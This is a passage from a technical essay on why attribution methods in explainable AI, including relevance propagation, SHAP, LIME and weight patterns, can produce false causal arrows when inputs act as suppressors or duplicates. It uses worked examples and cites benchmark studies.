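The best forecast of y_t is x₁ − x₂ at the previous step. Its squared derivative with respect to each input is 1, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues would wrongly identify both as direct causes if it applied. It doesn't apply because conditional exogeneity fails. The target has no direct causes among the measured series, so the assumption requires its hidden influence, z at the previous step, to be independent of every past measurement. But x₁ at the previous step contains that value of z. This dependence remains even though z is random from one step to the next, because z reaches x₁ one step before it reaches y.

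Measuring more series can add false arrows to a causal graph, even though it is the usual advice when hidden causes are a concern. The past of x₂ doesn't help to predict y when only these two series are analysed, so x₂ doesn't Granger-cause y. When x₁ is added, the past of x₂ does help, and the graph gains an arrow from x₂ to y. Only measuring z would remove the arrows from both x₁ and x₂ to y.

Imperfect instruments can easily lead to relevance for inputs that are not causes. Suppose z is a temperature that affects y, x₁ is a sensor's reading of z that drifts with the supply voltage, and x₂ is a log of that voltage. An arrow from x₁ to y is technically false but helps an engineer find the real cause, while an arrow from x₂ to y is misleading.

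### Weights and patterns

The problem already exists in linear models, which many people consider easy to interpret. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Stefan Haufe and co-workers distinguished a model's weights from its pattern. The weights describe how to extract a signal from the inputs. The pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input, which one can measure by the covariance of each input with the model's output:

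$$\mathbf{a} = \Sigma_x \mathbf{w}$$

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With unit variances for z and h, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) then give the pattern (1, 0), and the suppressor disappears.

Relevance propagation can achieve the same result with a different root point. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of deep Taylor decomposition, developed by Kindermans and colleagues, that estimates the disturbance from the training data and uses it as the root. In the example, this root is (0.5, 0.5), the measurement without the signal. The inputs differ from it by 1 and 0, so their relevances are 1 and 0 instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

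For a causal graph, however, the pattern introduces different errors. Suppose A causes B, B causes the target, and each step adds noise with a variance of 1. A also has a variance of 1.

| System | Direct causes | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = z + h, x₂ = h | None | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| A → B → target | B | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

In the chain, the weights correctly leave out A, which affects the target only through B, but the pattern includes A because A is correlated with the prediction. In the suppressor example, both the weights and the pattern falsely include x₁.

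### Attribution methods under test

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built a benchmark around this problem. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images with a class-dependent signal in the upper left and lower left corners, a disturbance unrelated to the class in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise across the whole image. A model could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left one, even though the upper right corner contained no information about the class.

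Linear classifiers were trained on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but most of the attribution methods still highlighted the upper right corner. LRP did so with both the basic rule and an αβ rule, and gave that corner much more relevance than the lower left one, which contained only signal. LRP was moderately successful at separating informative pixels from uninformative ones. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The pattern and methods derived from it came close to a perfect score.

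These classifiers had a single layer, so the basic rule's scores were each weight times its input. The errors therefore reflect how the classifiers used the pixels, and a rule based only on the weights and the input can't tell a suppressor from an informative pixel. The root point that Kindermans and colleagues estimate from the training data supplies the missing information, and their method was among those that came close to a perfect score.

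In the later theoretical paper, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a wider range of methods on a two-input problem. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The suppressor scored zero with the pattern, with two methods based on the model's average output at each value of an input, and with Shapley values based on the share of variance explained by a single fitted model.

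Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to the use of correlations in the training data. But one version of SHAP uses these correlations to fill in missing inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones, and it still fails. In the worked example with normally distributed z and h, it gives x₁ a score of 0.875 and the suppressor, x₂, a score of 0.125. The suppressor's score is now positive, although its weight in the model is negative.

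Tests that remove inputs and measure the loss of accuracy can't detect the mistake either. Removing x₂ from the perfect predictor raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which confirms that x₂ matters to the model.

The follow-up benchmark *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested popular methods on one linear and three nonlinear image tasks. The methods often did not significantly outperform random scores or a simple edge detector.

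### Is a suppressor important?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that developers usually design an attribution method without ever defining what a correct explanation would be. Their proposed minimum requirement, the statistical association property, is that any input with a nonzero score must be statistically associated with the target. LRP with its usual rules violates this requirement whenever a model uses a pure suppressor. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary but not sufficient for most practical uses of explanations, including scientific discovery and choosing targets for intervention.

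The opposing view is that the relevance of −0.5 correctly describes the model, and that a method which hid it would be wrong. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) provides an argument for this view. It distinguishes an object's real properties from the values that someone feeds into an algorithm. Those values cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations between the real properties, and a user can change one value without changing the others.

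Janzing and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, where both inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shapley values that fill in missing inputs according to their correlations give x₂ a score of 0.25 when both inputs are 1, although changing x₂ never affects the output. Shapley values that draw the missing inputs without regard to the known ones give x₂ a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues prefer the second version because it corresponds to intervening on the algorithm's inputs. By the same reasoning, the suppressor should keep its score.

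Their argument is convincing for questions about the model. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the model needs should keep x₂. But the same score can mislead someone who treats it as information about the world. Haufe and colleagues mention a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove an irrelevant difference from another input, and the score alone doesn't show which.

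Neither definition of importance identifies causes. The input x₁ affects the model's output and is associated with y, but doesn't cause it. Conversely, a real cause may have no association with the target on its own. If two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target is their product, then neither input alone says anything about the target, although both cause it. Martin and Haufe use an example of this kind to argue against scoring inputs one at a time. (Their printed version codes the inputs as 0 and 1, and with that coding each input is informative on its own.)

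### Relevance without information

An input's relevance may depend more on how it looks than on whether it is informative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The AUROC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned to rely on it.

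The watermark's pixels received roughly twice the average relevance in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. If relevance reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have received far more of it in the networks trained with an informative watermark than in the others. For LRP's epsilon rule, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 67% of the variation in the watermark's relative relevance. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained only 3%. For an αβ rule, the figures were 54% and 3%.

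Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had small values. The epsilon rule now gave the watermarked area less relevance than the same area without a watermark, as expected from a score that multiplies by the input. The αβ rule still highlighted the watermark.

The experiment shows that a bright watermark in a heatmap is weak evidence of a learned shortcut, though it doesn't rule out that the watermark affected the networks that received it as noise or had never seen it. The same applies to the copyright tag in the horse photographs. Removing the tag and rerunning the classifier would be a better test than the heatmap alone.

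### Duplicated inputs

A suppressor leads to the same false graph in every accurate network, but when an input is duplicated, equally accurate networks lead to different graphs.

Suppose x₁ causes y with a coefficient of 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Every predictor of the form

$$f = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

makes the same predictions on all possible data. The table gives the relevances when both inputs equal 1.

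| w | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Arrows to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | From x₁, which is correct |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | From both |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | From x₂ only |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | From both |

Each row is a faithful explanation of its own network. More data can't help choose between the networks, because every observation has x₁ = x₂ and the networks' outputs differ only when x₁ ≠ x₂.

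Forecasting can produce exact duplicates even if no two series are identical at the same moment. If x₂ repeats x₁ one step later, the latest value of x₂ equals the value of x₁ one step earlier. A network could then attribute the effect to either series. Wang and colleagues' transformer has a bias towards the most recent step, which would favour x₂, the wrong series. Their theorem doesn't cover exact ties.

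The theorem can cover near-copies, but learning the right weights can take a very large amount of data. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1. In a linear regression with 1,000 samples, the estimated weight of x₂ typically differs from its true value of zero by about 3.2. With 100,000 samples, it still differs by about 0.32. These errors barely affect the forecasts, since a false weight of 0.5 on x₂ raises the mean squared error from 1 to only 1.000025.

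### Sparsity penalties and repeated training

Many causal discovery methods penalise large weights or derivatives so that only useful connections remain. This can remove inputs that contribute little, but a suppressor contributes a lot. In the first example, suppose training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. For small λ, the weights are 1 − λ and −(1 − 1.5λ). The suppressor disappears only when λ reaches 2/3. By then the error is 0.56, higher than the 0.5 that x₁ alone gives without a penalty, and the false arrow from x₁ remains. The 2014 paper on neuroimaging notes that sparse models may need suppressors for optimal performance.

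When an input duplicates a real cause whose coefficient is 1, a model can give one of them weight w and the other 1 − w. The penalty on absolute weights is the same for every w between 0 and 1, so it doesn't favor the real cause. A penalty on squared derivatives, like the one Zhou and colleagues use in JRNGC-F, is lowest at w = 0.5, so the model keeps both arrows. Each input then has a squared derivative of 0.25, so a weaker cause with a coefficient of 0.6 and a squared derivative of 0.36 would rank above the stronger one.

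Retraining with several random seeds can reveal that the data don't determine how weight is divided between duplicate inputs. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, two identical inputs always receive the same weight updates, so the difference between their weights never changes. For example, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers who see such disagreement should report the pair as indistinguishable. But if all the starting weights are tiny, every run ends near 0.5 and 0.5, so the runs agree even though the inputs are still indistinguishable.

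Seeds are no help with suppressors. Every successful run finds the weights 1 and −1, and so draws the same two false arrows.

### Corrections based on the data

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern approach to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, then converts the approximation's weights into a pattern, using training examples weighted by how close they are to that input. PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS. It needs the training data and enough examples near the input, and the researchers simplify images into larger regions to make this feasible.

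Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate their method with three inputs, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where the target is the sign of s₁ × s₂. The third input is a suppressor, and they derive a score of exactly zero for it. But the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and covariances among nearby examples can be quite different. Suppose the method is applied to x₁ − x₂, with normally distributed z and h and a bell-shaped weighting of the examples. The suppressor's score is zero when the weighting is very wide, but it is half the size of x₁'s score at a width of 1 and 99% of that size at a width of 0.1. At least in this example, there is a trade-off between making the explanation more local and keeping the suppressor's score near zero.

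Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, changes how Shapley values treat the other inputs. Ordinary Shapley values ask how much one input improves the prediction once the others have been observed. In cc-Shapley, the others are instead set to their values by intervention:

$$I = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

where do(S) means that someone sets the inputs in S, regardless of their usual causes. Setting a patient's glucose level breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer says anything about diabetes and gets a score of zero.

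Calculating these values without running the experiments requires knowing the causal graph, and Martin and Haufe also assume that the graph has no hidden common causes. This makes cc-Shapley useful for explaining a prediction in a well-understood system, but not for discovering an unknown graph. A nonzero score still doesn't show that an input causes the outcome, since glucose keeps its positive score even though diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse.

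Sometimes the data alone can reveal a suppressor. In the lagged example, x₁ is correlated with both x₂ and the next value of y, but x₂ isn't correlated with that value of y. If x₁ caused y, x₂ would normally be correlated with y too, through x₁. Barring an exact coincidence, x₁ and y must therefore have a hidden common cause. L-PCMCI, which Wang and colleagues run on their transformer's graph, can use this reasoning to remove false arrows. The reasoning becomes unreliable if the disturbance and the signal are slightly correlated, and it can't be applied to exact duplicates.

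### Interventional data

Experiments on the system itself can correct both kinds of error if they change the right variable. The table shows the best predictor of y in the suppressor example when experimenters replace one measured variable with random values.

| Data | Best predictor | Arrows to y |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | x₁ − x₂ | From both |
| x₂ set at random | 0.5x₁ | From x₁ |
| x₁ set at random | 0 | None |

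Randomising x₂ removes only its own arrow, because x₁ still contains the signal. Randomising x₁ removes both arrows, because x₂ was useful only for removing noise from x₁.

The network also needs a marker showing which samples come from the experiment. If half the samples have a randomised x₁ with the same variance as before, and nobody marks them, the best linear predictor is about 0.29x₁ − 0.14x₂, so both false arrows are weaker but still present.

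When x₂ is a duplicate of x₁, randomising x₁ doesn't distinguish the predictors, because x₂ copies the new values. Experimenters have to set x₂ separately so that the two inputs differ. Then y still follows x₁, and only the predictor with w = 1 remains accurate.

In systems this small, the experimenters wouldn't need a network, because they could change an input and check whether y responds. With hundreds of candidate causes, relevance scores could help them decide which experiments to run first, although a suppressor may rank high.
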